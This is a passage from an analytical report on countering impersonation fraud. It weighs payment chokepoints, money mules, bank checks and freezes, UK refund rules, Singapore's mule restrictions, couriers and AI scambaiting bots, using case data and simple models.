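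Offenders can also route money through more intermediaries to hide where it goes. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025), which presents a way to detect laundering through many small transfers, notes that each extra layer of intermediaries adds fees and a risk that the money will disappear. If each layer takes 10% of what it receives, three layers leave the offenders with about 73% of the original payment.

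### What happened when banks stopped serving spammers

Spam provides the best-documented test of a payment chokepoint. Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, then traced the companies behind shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. They bought goods to see which banks took the card payments. The 76 purchases with usable bank records went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume. The 95% figure assumes that shops in the same sales programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the purchases.

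Domain registration, like banking, was concentrated. A single Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names. But a spammer could buy a new name for less than a dollar, while a new merchant account took days or weeks to set up. Four months later, many of the programmes had changed banks, but the researchers found only one bank that was not in the original group.

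McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales programmes for two years and completed 429 purchases through 30 banks. During that time, owners of counterfeited brands began to complain to the card networks, which could fine the sellers' banks. The researchers checked what happened to each programme's next purchase after one of its merchant accounts went out of use:

| Next purchase | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
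|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints were followed by many more changes of bank but hardly any more closures. Changing banks could still be expensive, because the old bank might keep money it had held back to cover refunds and fines. Among software sellers, 38% had no further successful purchases after a complaint, compared with 18% otherwise, but only 16 software accounts received complaints.

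Other evidence also suggests that the software campaign worked. One manufacturer targeted every programme and each new account the programmes opened, and sellers announced on underground forums that they were closing. Savage (2013) reports that 90% of the counterfeit-software programmes shut down. The campaign against online pharmacies was less thorough, and more of them survived.

The sellers also adapted. By mid-2012, close to 70% of the pharmacy transactions carried a false category, such as cosmetics or groceries, compared with about 10% in 2010. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products, so it no longer had grounds to object. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep investigators out, and one of their advertisers complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. McCoy (2016) reported that rogue payment processors were by then sharing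 blacklists to filter out test purchases.

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) generalises this pattern, arguing that organised fraudsters cannot simultaneously operate at scale, keep costs low and spread their cash-out over many accounts. Software can create thousands of false customers, but each receiving account needs an identity check or a recruit, so fraudsters reuse a few. That reuse makes the fraudsters easier to detect. In one case of promotion abuse, a warning sign that was right about only 16% of users was right more than 91% of the time once the researchers looked for recipients where it clustered. The evidence comes from a commercial platform, and He and Loh expect the pattern to weaken where cryptocurrency exchanges have lax controls.

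Payment could be a weaker chokepoint for impersonation fraud than for spam. A spammer's merchant account served many willing customers for months, so losing it was expensive, whereas a mule account may take only one or two payments. The card networks could pressure banks around the world, but nobody has similar power over bank transfers, cryptocurrency and gold. The spam studies are a good reason to look for concentration among receiving banks or mule recruiters, but an analyst still has to show that it exists.

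### Are mules scarcer than victims?

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that mules, not stolen passwords, limit theft from American consumers' bank accounts. American rules generally require banks to refund customers for electronic transfers they did not authorise. If such transfers were also untraceable and irreversible, a dishonest customer could send money to herself, deny having done it and claim a refund. Banks therefore need to be able to reverse transfers, so a thief with a password can move the money but may not be able to keep it.

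A mule lets the thief keep money from a transfer that the bank can reverse. In the researchers' example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and sends the other $8,100 on by Western Union. When the victim reports the theft, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim then loses nothing, and the mule has lost the $8,100 that the thief gained.

Passwords were plentiful by comparison. One network of infected computers, Torpig, collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year at that rate. Using them all would take as many mules if each mule handled one transfer. Florêncio and Herley also cite a Cisco estimate that there could be up to 10,000 stolen credentials for each one that mules could use. They conclude that password theft feeds a "narrow pipe of mules", so reducing the theft might not reduce the harm. Their earlier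 paper, *Phishing and Money Mules*, also identified mule recruitment as the bottleneck.

Florêncio and Herley treat the low asking prices for stolen passwords as a sign that emptying accounts is hard, but they also warn that nobody has documented a completed sale. The passwords may be cheap because many of them are useless. The evidence that banks can reverse transfers is more direct. In five thefts from organisations that the journalist Brian Krebs reported, banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million of the $5.0 million stolen, but five publicised cases may not be typical.

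The argument applies only partly to payments that victims authorise. Banks have less obligation to refund these payments, so a thief may not need a mule to make the transfer final. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle. In 2023 these banks reimbursed victims of authorised scams 12% of the time and victims of unauthorised fraud 38% of the time. Even the rate for unauthorised fraud is far below what Florêncio and Herley's reasoning assumes. In authorised fraud, mules matter more for keeping the offender's name off the receiving account and for providing new accounts when banks freeze old ones.

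It is also unclear whether persuaded victims outnumber the available accounts. Thieves can store stolen passwords until a mule account is available, but a frightened parent will not wait a week to send money. Persuasion has also taken a lot of work, occupying most of the staff in the Myanmar scam division described earlier. If the group had already been securing more payments than it could receive, its managers would have had little reason to employ so many people to persuade victims. That group took payment in cryptocurrency, though, so a shortage of mule accounts may never have limited it.

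As AI makes victims easier to persuade, bank-transfer fraud could become more like password theft, with more victims willing to pay than accounts to receive their money. Testing this would require comparing the number of payments that groups induce with the number of accounts they have available. None of the case records or studies described so far contains both numbers.

### A provisional ranking by track

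The best target depends on how the victim pays, so it makes more sense to rank the steps separately for each track.

| Track | Best candidate | Reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive impersonation by bank transfer | Release of the payment, then the receiving account | Someone at the company or bank can check a large transfer, and few accounts can receive millions without raising questions | Nobody has measured how scarce such accounts are |
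| Smaller frauds by bank transfer | Receiving accounts | Each freeze forces the group to find another account | Mules may be easy to recruit, and victims may switch to other routes |
| Relative or official impersonation paid in cash or gold | Collection | Someone must meet the victim or pick up a package, and can make only a limited number of trips | Offenders may find new couriers quickly |
| Any impersonation paid in cryptocurrency | The victim's purchase of the cryptocurrency | Wallets are unlimited, but an exchange or kiosk operator can still question the buyer | The victim can try another seller |

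Contact and persuasion rank lower because offenders can usually change the story or contact more people. Executive impersonation is a partial exception because a limited number of companies can wire millions of dollars. Most of the attempts alleged in the $129 million indictment apparently failed, so that group may have had more accounts than it needed for the money it stole. If so, making its impersonations of executives less convincing would have reduced its income, and it could not have replaced that income indefinitely by calling more companies.

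## Stopping and freezing payments

A fraudulent payment is easiest to stop before it leaves the victim's account, because then nobody has to trace the money or argue about who should get it back. Once it has left, banks and police have to freeze the money before money mules withdraw it or move it on.

### Checks inside a company

In a call-back check, an employee who receives a payment instruction phones the executive or supplier to confirm it. A cloned voice is little help against this check, because the offender doesn't control the real executive's phone. The number has to come from the company's own records. In the $129 million indictment, the fake executive allegedly put employees in touch with the false lawyer, so anyone who checked by phoning the lawyer would have reached another member of the group.

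Two-person approval requires a second employee to release the payment. It adds protection only if the second employee checks something independently. Suppose an offender can deceive any one employee 30% of the time. The offender would deceive two employees who judge independently 9% of the time, but would still succeed 30% of the time if the second simply trusts the first.

The way victims discover these frauds is part of the case for these checks. The Singapore Police Force recorded 262 cases of business email compromise in the first half of 2026. Losses nearly tripled from a year earlier to S$57.3 million, even though total scam losses fell. Victims typically discovered the fraud when the real supplier chased a late payment, or when they spoke to the boss who had supposedly written to them. With a call-back, employees have that conversation before the money leaves. But these records include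 only frauds that succeeded, so they don't show how many frauds call-backs stopped, or how often employees skip the check when the chief executive seems to be in a hurry.

Offenders try to keep other people out of the decision to pay. The nondisclosure agreement in the New York case gave the employee a reason not to consult colleagues, though it did not get the transfer past the operations department. In a variant from Singapore, someone posing as a chief executive asks an employee to buy gift cards in a shop and send the codes, which probably bypasses the company's payment approvals.

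### Checking the payee's name

A bank can also compare the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if they differ. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's payments regulator, the largest British banking groups introduced this check from 2020. These groups handled about 90% of the relevant payments, and more firms added the check in 2023 and 2024.

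The check can help only if the victim means to pay someone other than the person who receives the money. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls such cases "malicious redirection", in which the offender diverts money the victim intended for a genuine person or company. They include false invoices, fake executives and callers posing as banks or police. In "malicious payee" fraud, the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay, but the goods, investment or romance are false.

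Redirection accounted for over £210 million of Britain's authorised fraud losses in 2020, more than half the total. In 2025 it accounted for £139 million, just under a quarter, while losses from malicious payees rose 35% in a year to £437 million. This pattern is what one would expect if name checks worked, and UK Finance thinks they may have helped. But banks also improved their warnings and monitoring over the same years, so the figures cannot show how much of the fall came from name checks.

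Offenders can get around checks on the payee's name. A caller posing as the victim's bank can explain a mismatch in advance, for example by saying that the "safe account" is in an officer's name. The displayed name may also be false. Singapore's PayNow payment service let customers choose a nickname, and scammers used nicknames to pose as legitimate people and organisations. Banks withdrew the feature for retail customers in June 2026.

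### Delays and questions at the bank

A delay lets the caller's pressure wear off and gives someone else a chance to ask what the payment is for. Major retail banks in Singapore make customers wait before certain risky changes take effect, such as a higher transfer limit. Since October 2025, they have also held or blocked payments that would take a large sum out of an account with a high balance. Limiting the checks to these cases means the banks interrupt fewer legitimate payments. Singapore introduced these delays alongside many other measures, so their effect is hard to isolate.

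Delaying a payment does little if the victim still believes the scammer. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who keep trying to pay a scammer despite warnings. They issued 18 orders in the first year. Either most victims eventually accept a warning, or the police use the power only in extreme cases.

Warning people who are already paying scammers seems to save large sums. In the first half of 2026, police and banks in Singapore sent text messages to more than 9,180 apparent victims, and the police credit these messages with preventing over S$99.5 million in losses, or about S$10,800 per person. This is probably most of the S$127.1 million in losses that the police say they and their partners prevented in that period. The FBI warned 3,780 cryptocurrency investors in 2025 and estimates that this saved them about $226 million,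 or $60,000 each. All these figures depend on an assumption about how much the victims would otherwise have sent. Without a warning, a victim with S$50,000 left might have lost all of it or stopped paying the next day.

When a victim wants cash, a bank teller may be the last person able to question the payment. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a fraud call the police, who come to the branch. UK Finance reports 12,034 emergency calls, 136 arrests and £58.8 million in prevented losses in 2025, or about £4,900 per call. These figures include frauds other than impersonation. About one call in 90 led to an arrest, so the scheme protects customers far more often than it catches offenders. In one example, staff called the police about customers who had paid roofers £16,000 for guttering work and came back for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van.

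The Dover mother's $15,000 withdrawal is the kind of transaction this scheme is designed to catch. Scammers in Singapore who pose as officials now often ask for cash, gold or luxury watches in person. Some ask for the victim's bank card and PIN, so an accomplice can withdraw the money from an ATM without facing a teller. The police have responded by working with dealers in precious metals and stones as well as banks, since a jeweller may now be the only person who sees the victim before the handover.

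### Cryptocurrency kiosks

The FBI received 13,460 complaints involving cryptocurrency kiosks in 2025. People aged 60 and over lost at least 66% of the $389 million involved.

A daily limit would work mainly by delaying payments. The average loss was about $28,900, so with a limit of $2,000 a day the average victim would have to visit a kiosk on 15 different days to lose as much. Each trip gives a relative or the operator another chance to intervene. But the limit has to cover a customer's deposits across all companies. If each company counts only the deposits at its own machines, a caller can send the victim to a competitor's. A ban would avoid that problem, but honest customers would lose access to the machines too.

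A kiosk limit or ban is better tested by comparing a place that introduces one with similar places that do not, because national totals cannot show whether it works. The comparison should include losses through other payment routes. In a hypothetical example, kiosk losses in one state fall from $20 million to $8 million after it sets a limit, while losses in comparable states rise from $20 million to $24 million. The limit seems to have prevented $16 million in kiosk losses. But if losses through gift cards, couriers and online exchanges rise by $6 million more than they do in the other states, the net saving is only $10 million. A real evaluation would also have to check that kiosk losses in the state and the comparison states followed parallel trends before the limit.

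Even a perfect ban on kiosks could remove only a small part of cryptocurrency fraud, because they account for about 3.4% of the cryptocurrency losses reported to the FBI. The benefit could be much larger for older people who would not know how to open an exchange account, because losing the kiosk might end the fraud unless the caller can send a courier.

### Recalls and freezes

After a bank transfer, the victim's bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, a request called a recall. The receiving bank may also freeze the account so that nobody can move the money while the banks and police sort out the claim. In the United States, a team at IC3 coordinates such freezes through what the FBI calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. The team contacts the receiving bank and, if it learns that the money has moved, asks the next bank to freeze it. For transfers abroad, it works with the Treasury's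 financial crimes unit and foreign police.

In 2025 the team used this process in 3,900 incidents in which offenders had tried to steal $1.164 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%.

That success rate does not apply to the average victim. The $679 million equals about 3% of all losses reported to IC3 that year, and the 3,900 incidents amount to fewer than one in 250 complaints. The incidents involved an average of about $298,000, compared with an average loss of $20,700 across all complaints. They are probably cases in which someone sent the money through a bank, noticed the fraud quickly and knew where the money had gone. More than half of all reported losses involved cryptocurrency, where there may be no receiving bank to call.

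For executive impersonation, a fairer comparison is with losses from business email compromise, which totaled $3.05 billion. The frozen money equals 22% of that amount, but the share of those losses that was frozen is lower because the team also froze money from tech support fraud and account takeovers.

Older people benefit much less from payment freezes. Victims aged 60 and over accounted for 37% of all reported losses but less than 6% of the money in these incidents. Banks froze $32.9 million for them, or about 0.4% of what their age group lost. This may be partly because older victims often lose cash, gold or cryptocurrency, and because many realise too late that they have been defrauded.

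A freeze can also protect the next victim. In March 2025 the team froze the account that had received the Missouri home buyer's $1.3 million. The next month a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The team recognised the account from its records of the earlier complaint and alerted the receiving bank, which asked the Oregon bank to confirm that the payment instructions were genuine. The instructions were fraudulent, and the Oregon bank recalled the wire. A freeze doesn't return money to its owner, so federal prosecutors filed a forfeiture action to recover the stolen funds.

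Who asks for the freeze can also matter. In August 2025 a group of home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster posing as their lawyers. They told their own bank, and their real lawyers tried but failed to reach the receiving bank. After the buyers complained to IC3, the team contacted the receiving bank and learned that, luckily, all the money was still there and on hold.

### What is left in the account

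Police in Singapore froze S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026, equal to about 24% of the S$410.6 million in reported scam losses. The amount frozen was equal to 12% of losses in cryptocurrency (S$8 million against S$65.5 million) and 26% of losses in ordinary money (S$89.7 million against S$345.1 million). These percentages are rough because some of the frozen money may have come from earlier frauds.

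Most mule accounts probably hold little when police reach them. The Singapore Police Force reports that a joint operation by ten Asian and North American jurisdictions in the first half of 2026 seized about S$207 million from over 101,000 frozen accounts, or about S$2,000 per account. Separate operations within Singapore froze 923 mule accounts and seized S$1.33 million, or about S$1,400 each. Freezing such an account may help mainly by stopping the fraud group from using it, a benefit that the amount of money frozen does not measure.

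In a trial in Singapore, police gave selected banks the numbers of scam-linked accounts and details of their holders. For every account the police shared, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. One report could therefore lead banks to disrupt two or more accounts. If the supply of accounts limits how many frauds a group can complete, losing accounts could hurt it more than losing the money in them. A fuller evaluation would measure how many honest customers the banks cut off by mistake, how long the extra accounts would otherwise have lasted, and how quickly offenders replaced them. Singapore's government has proposed a law to extend such sharing to online platforms, telephone companies and cryptocurrency firms.

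### The first few minutes

Recovery figures from different countries can look contradictory because each divides a different amount of money by a different total.

| Place and period | Money counted | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | Frozen | Attempted thefts in selected incidents | 58% |
| United States, 2025 | Frozen | All reported losses | 3% |
| Singapore, first half of 2026 | Frozen | All reported scam losses | 24% |
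| Britain, first year of mandatory refunds | Recovered by the victim's bank | Claims that qualified for a refund | 16% |
| Brazil, 2025 | Returned through the central bank's scheme | Fraud claims the banks accepted | 9% |

The Brazilian and British figures are closest to what a fraud victim who sent an instant payment might expect banks to recover. In Brazil, receiving banks can also hold suspicious payments before anyone complains, and the central bank separately counts the money returned from these holds.

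The main obstacle is speed, because most of the money has usually gone by the time the first account is blocked. *PixSim*, a simulator of Brazilian instant payments, bases its three-minute forwarding delay on a real case in which offenders took money from five victims and moved R$863,000 through four layers of accounts in under five hours. The simulator assumes that the quickest 35% of victims take a median of 20 minutes to decide to report, and that the others take a median of five days. A message from one bank to the other then takes one to three minutes.

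Offenders in the simulation kept 79% of the money they took when nobody intervened before payments went through. The simulated banks tried two rules for using a team of analysts. Under the fixed rule, the bank automatically blocked the riskiest payments and sent a further set to the analysts, however long the queue was. Under the flexible rule, it sent fewer payments for review when the queue grew.

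| Simulated team | Money lost under the fixed rule | Money lost under the flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Six analysts | 12% | 22% |
| Three analysts | 32% | 31% |

The fixed rule was much better with a full team, but halving the team from six analysts to three removed its advantage. With three analysts, 77% of its alerts expired before anyone looked at them, and those payments went through. Under the flexible rule, only 12% expired. The timing of analysts' hours mattered as much as the number of analysts. With six analysts, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired when hours were spread evenly over the day, but only 2% did when the same hours followed the flow of payments.

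The exact percentages mean little outside the simulation. It assumes that every bank follows the same rule, that an analyst takes about six minutes per case, and that analysts recognise 55% of the scams in which a victim has been persuaded to pay. Its fraud scores may also be better than real ones. With a weaker score, the fixed rule still lost 57% of the money with a full team. The simulation is more useful for showing that an alert has no value if nobody reviews it in time, so a bank that buys better detection software without enough analysts may gain little.

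Brazil has since changed its real rules. In 2025, a receiving bank could investigate a complaint before blocking the money, which might take a day. From February 2026, banks had to block the money as soon as they received a complaint, though regulators did not enforce the new rules until May. Between February and April, the share returned rose from 9% to 14%. The simulator reproduced only about a third of that rise, and the cases had also changed, with banks making fewer but much larger full refunds. Since May, banks have also had to follow the money into the next accounts, which the simulator projects will raise the recovery rate to about 24%.

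### Making banks share the loss

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most consumers who lose money to APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were not careful enough, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

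Refunding victims takes nothing from the offender, but the rule could still reduce fraud because it gives banks a reason to prevent it, especially those that receive the payments. Before the change, a firm whose customer's account received stolen money generally paid nothing towards the victim's refund, whereas now any mule account it opens can cost it money.

Frontier Economics found that the value of APP fraud was about 21% lower in the first year than before the policy, a fall of £73 million a year. Yet UK Finance reported that authorised fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. The two studies measure different things:

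| | Frontier Economics | UK Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 |
| Baseline | April to December 2023, adjusted for the season | 2024 |
| When a fraud counts | When the victim paid | When the firm closed the claim |
| Slow reports | Excluded if the victim took more than six months | Included when the claim closes |
| Payments covered | Consumers' domestic payments through the main instant system | Also business accounts, international payments and other systems |

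Suppose a victim paid a fake investment adviser in June 2024, realised it was a fraud in October 2025 and had the claim settled in December 2025. UK Finance would count the loss in its 2025 total, although the victim paid before the refund rule began. Frontier Economics would leave it out because the victim reported it 16 months after paying. Neither total would include the loss of a victim who paid in June 2025 and still hasn't realised it was a fraud.

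Differences in dates and coverage help explain why the two sources contradict each other. When Frontier Economics rearranged its data by the date of the claim and left out investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed. Investment scams alone cost £221.5 million in 2025, and victims may take an average of 18 months to report them. The different baselines do not explain the contradiction, because the UK Finance total rises even more when measured from 2023 instead of 2024, from £459.7 million to £576.4 million, or 25%.

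In its response to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) argued that counting by payment date gives an incomplete picture because some victims realise very late that they have been defrauded. That is a fair criticism of any claim that the policy reduced investment or romance fraud. It matters less when someone sends money to a fake bank official and finds out the next day. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has a third set of figures, which uses closed claims but excludes payments made before the policy began or outside its scope. An analyst should check which of the three sets of figures a headline is based on.

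The two studies have similar findings on impersonation. In the UK Finance figures, losses in the redirection group fell from roughly £160 million in 2024 to £139 million in 2025, while purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams drove total losses up.

The refund rule's contribution to the £73 million fall is harder to estimate, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence is that fraud fell most where the new incentive was strongest. The five firms whose accounts had received the most fraud as a share of incoming payments cut that share by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest shares cut theirs by 23% at most. Some of this difference could be regression to the mean, since a firm with an unusually bad year will often have a better one afterwards. Interviews also suggest that the rule had a real effect. One firm that had not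 belonged to the earlier voluntary refund scheme called the new rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls.

Some offenders seem to have switched to other payment routes. Losses from international payments, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges under false pretences rose from about £59 million to £153 million. But they were already growing before the policy, and much of that money is included in the data behind the £73 million estimate.

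These shifts could wipe out most of the gain. The firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for frauds that victims had not yet reported and subtracted the whole £39 million rise in international losses, which gave a range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. That range is probably too pessimistic, because some of the international fraud would have happened anyway and domestic fraud might have grown without the rule.

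There is little sign so far that the refund rule has made customers careless. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed, and firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not taken enough care. Customers may become less careful if more of them learn about the rule.

### Finding accounts before a victim pays

The Oregon wire failed because a previous victim had exposed the receiving account. AI scambaiters try to expose such accounts without needing a victim first. In the deployment described earlier, about a third of the mature conversations produced payment details.

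Scammers usually reveal an account only late in the conversation, once they believe the victim is real. Satyam and colleagues model this as a guessing game in which each reply makes the scammer more or less suspicious. The scammer may expose an account by mistaking a bot for a victim, or lose a payment by mistaking a victim for a bot. Scambaiting can therefore protect some people even when it uncovers no accounts, because a suspicious scammer will abandon some real victims.

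In the model, fraud stops paying once bots make up a large enough share of the people scammers talk to. How large depends on what an exposed account is worth. Suppose 5% of real victims pay an average of $5,000, so that each conversation with a real person earns the scammer $250. Suppose also that 32% of conversations with bots expose an account. If *r* is the share of bots and *C* the cost of losing an account, the scammer breaks even when

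250 × (1 − *r*) = 0.32 × *C* × *r*

If freezing a mule account costs the scammer only the $500 needed to recruit another mule, scambaiting bots would have to make up about 61% of his conversations before he lost money. If the freeze also traps $5,000 passing through the account, that share drops to about 12%. The dollar amounts are invented, but the comparison suggests that scambaiting works best when the bank acts while money is still arriving.

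Satyam and colleagues also find that defenders win the arms race under their model's starting assumptions, because making bots more convincing helps defenders more than an equal improvement in detection helps scammers. But real scammers may find cheaper ways to screen people, such as asking for a small payment first.

Extracting an account number does not prevent a loss on its own. The bank still has to confirm that the account is part of a fraud, since a scammer could give a stranger's details to waste the bank's time. The holder may also be a victim, like the owner of the account in the Missouri and Oregon cases. To measure the losses scambaiting prevents, an analyst would need to know how many reported accounts banks confirmed and froze, how much money was in them or on its way, and how many the banks had already found by other means.

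## Acting against money mules, couriers, phone lines and scam compounds

Freezing a mule account does not stop its holder from lending scammers another one. In Singapore in 2024, a woman received a conditional warning for letting someone move stolen money through her bank account. She then did the same with accounts at two other banks, and one of those accounts received S$8,000 from another victim. The Singaporean minister Goh (2026) used her case to argue for restricting what mules can do as well as freezing their accounts, in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*.

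### How offenders recruit mules

Scammers in Singapore pay mules for access to bank accounts, phone lines or Singpass, the national digital identity. Scammers usually find these people through messaging and social media, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Proportion of Arrested Scam-Related Money Mules Who Were Unwitting Accomplices* (2025). In one case Goh described, a 30-year-old man answered a Telegram post seeking people to lend their accounts on Carousell, an online marketplace, for "business purposes". He verified his account with Singpass, replaced the email address and handed over the login, and scammers then used the account. They had bought an identity that other users would trust, and he did not need to handle any stolen money.

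Many mules are young, and many do it only briefly. Cardiff University's *Most money laundering arrests involve people under the age of 30* (2026) reports that 36 police forces in England and Wales arrested 8,956 adults under 30 for money laundering between January 2020 and January 2025, though not all of them were mules. The Home Office's *Lived experiences of money muling* surveyed 208 people in Britain but did not aim for a representative sample. *Inside the minds of money mules*, a summary by the law firm TLT, says that about 36% of the muling respondents reported happened only once, and most of it lasted less than a month.

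Police catch mules more easily than the people who recruit them. *Whack-a-Mule*, by the British security think tank RUSI, points out that arrested mules may fear revenge if they cooperate, and that prosecutors must prove a recruiter's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In Singapore, it has been hard to prove even that a mule belongs to a syndicate, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Local recruitment patterns for scam money mule networks* (2026). Police there order online platforms to remove recruitment adverts, but the ministry gives no figures on whether this makes mules harder to recruit.

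### Restricting identified mules

Since October 2025, Singapore's Facility Restriction Framework has limited access to banking and phone services for people with a warning, fine, charge or conviction for a mule offence, and for suspects whom the police think likely to help scammers again. They may lose access to online banking, cash machines, bank cards and new phone lines. In 2026 the government added restrictions on opening cryptocurrency accounts and on using Singpass to open bank accounts, take out phone lines or register companies. The restrictions generally last one year for a first-time mule and three years for a repeat offender.

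Some British data suggest why online banking and cards are sensible targets. The RUSI study *Following the Fraud* traced money leaving known mules' accounts at Lloyds Bank. AML Analytics' summary of the study, also titled *Following the Fraud* (2025), reports that 57% of the money left through Britain's instant payment system and another 20% went by debit card to currency exchange, remittance and cryptocurrency firms. A mule under the Singapore restrictions could still move money at a bank counter, but would have to do so in front of staff.

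By 30 June 2026, the Singapore Police Force and its partners had restricted 1,423 money mules, 1,439 people who had supplied phone lines, and 53 companies. Some people belong to both of the first two groups, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

The framework can prevent only the frauds that these people would otherwise have helped commit. Restricting a mule who would not have reoffended prevents no fraud, but the mule still loses a year of online banking. Suppose each of the 1,423 money mules would otherwise have supplied two more accounts within a year, which is probably an overestimate. The restrictions would then keep about 2,850 accounts from scammers. Police in Singapore froze more than 15,000 accounts in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, so scammers would still have most of their supply.

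Nobody has published a reoffending rate. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 whether the restrictions worked, the home affairs minister reported "positive early results" but said it was too soon to assess them (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Measures to Curb Money Mule Activities*, 2026). A useful evaluation would compare how many restricted mules supplied another account with how many did so among similar people whose cases ended shortly before October 2025.

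Banks and telephone companies have applied the restrictions voluntarily or under their regulators' rules, because the police had no power to compel them. Goh, opening the September 2026 debate, proposed orders that would let the police compel them, for up to three years per person. Offenders look for gaps between firms. In the British data, digital banks and other newer payment firms received a disproportionate share of the money that mules sent on. Scammers in Singapore have begun directing victims to payment apps instead of banks.

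### Punishment and deterrence

Singapore introduced caning for scam offences on 30 December 2025. Scammers and syndicate members and recruiters face at least six strokes, while courts may give mules up to 12. In the first half of 2026, the offenders sentenced to caning received one to three strokes and prison terms averaging 26 months. They were apparently all mules, since the other offenders face a minimum of six strokes.

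The threat of caning also doesn't apply to many potential mules, because Singapore law exempts women and men over 50. The Singapore Police Force's *Police investigate 255 Scammers And Money Mules In Islandwide Enforcement Operation* (2026) describes a two-week operation in July in which 83 of the 255 suspects were women and the suspects' ages ranged from 16 to 77.

The number of people under investigation has fallen, as it might if punishment deterred mules, but the number of scams has also fallen. The table combines figures from four police reports, including the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025) and *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025). The last column is calculated from the others.

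| Period | Mules and scammers investigated | Charged | Reported scams | Investigated per 100 scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 8,000 | Over 660 | 51,501 | 16 |
| 2025 | Over 7,000 | Over 940 | 37,308 | 19 |
| First half of 2025 | Over 3,500 | Over 500 | 19,644 | 18 |
| First half of 2026 | Over 2,900 | At least 470 | 16,821 | 17 |

The ratio hardly changed after caning began. Caning may have had no effect, and the police may have investigated fewer mules because there were fewer scams. Or caning may have made mules scarcer, and scams fell because offenders had fewer accounts. The second explanation would fit if the supply of mules limited the number of scams, but it does not explain why reported scams had already fallen by 28% in 2025, before caning began.

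The amount recruiters offer mules would be better evidence. If people are afraid to lend their accounts, recruiters should have to offer more. Police could record the offers in recruitment adverts before taking them down. None of the Singapore reports includes these amounts.

They also do not measure how quickly offenders replace a lost mule. Goh justified a proposed power to disable accounts on suspicion by citing how quickly syndicates create and replace them, but gave no number. The closest measurement comes from a different crime. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) followed services that attacked websites for a fee and took payment through PayPal. The average life of their PayPal accounts fell from slightly over a week to about 3.5 days after researchers began reporting them. Most of the services then had more frequent and longer interruptions in taking payments, but two avoided major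 interruptions by replacing accounts aggressively. A fraud group might find this harder if each new bank account needs another person willing to pass an identity check.

### What restrictions cost unwitting mules

Some mules believe they have a real job or are doing someone a favour. The Singapore police say they do not intend to charge people whom scammers genuinely tricked, but they keep no data on how many there are, so nobody can say how often the restrictions fall on people who are also victims of the fraud.

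A bank can seriously harm an unwitting mule even without a prosecution. In Britain, the consequences range from a temporary account freeze to losing all banking services and getting a fraud marker, which can make it hard to get credit, insurance or a job in finance. TLT reports that some mules in the Home Office study had their accounts closed without explanation.

Singapore has tried to limit this harm. People under its restrictions can still receive wages and government payments, withdraw money at a branch, and appeal to the police. In 2025, its major retail banks offered nearly 8,300 basic accounts to people who had lost their ordinary ones, and local banks were due to extend the offer to almost every affected citizen and permanent resident from October 2026. These protections make it easier to justify acting on suspicion. But a year without online banking is still a considerable penalty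 for someone who works long hours or cannot easily reach a branch.

### Couriers

A courier takes risks that a caller abroad does not, because the courier has to be near the victim at a time the victim knows in advance. If the victim or a relative realises what is happening, the police can wait at the door. Even if nobody does, the courier may appear on a camera, use a traceable car or phone, and leave carrying the evidence.

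A courier's cumulative risk of arrest rises with each visit. If police catch him on 5% of visits, he will make an average of 19 collections before his first arrest. At €30,000 a visit, the value of the collection in the Greek case, that comes to €570,000. If police catch him on 10% of visits, the average drops to nine collections and €270,000. Doubling the arrest rate more than halves what each courier brings in, although the managers may have another courier ready.

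Offenders reduce their own risk by passing it to others. In November 2025, police in Singapore arrested a 73-year-old Malaysian woman on suspicion of collecting cash and gold in at least three cases, according to The Vibes' *Malaysian woman arrested in Singapore over gold and cash scam* (2025). Offenders told other victims in Singapore to leave their valuables at a particular spot so that the courier never had to meet them. The ride-share drivers in Florida did not know they were couriers.

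Offenders still collect in person because it can bring in very large sums that no bank can recall. The FBI received about 725 gold-courier complaints in 2025, with an average loss of about $430,000, compared with roughly $45,000 for all tech support fraud and $25,000 for all government impersonation. This gap does not show that offenders would take far more from an ordinary victim by switching to gold, because a complaint may cover several handovers and offenders may send couriers mainly to victims who have a lot to lose.

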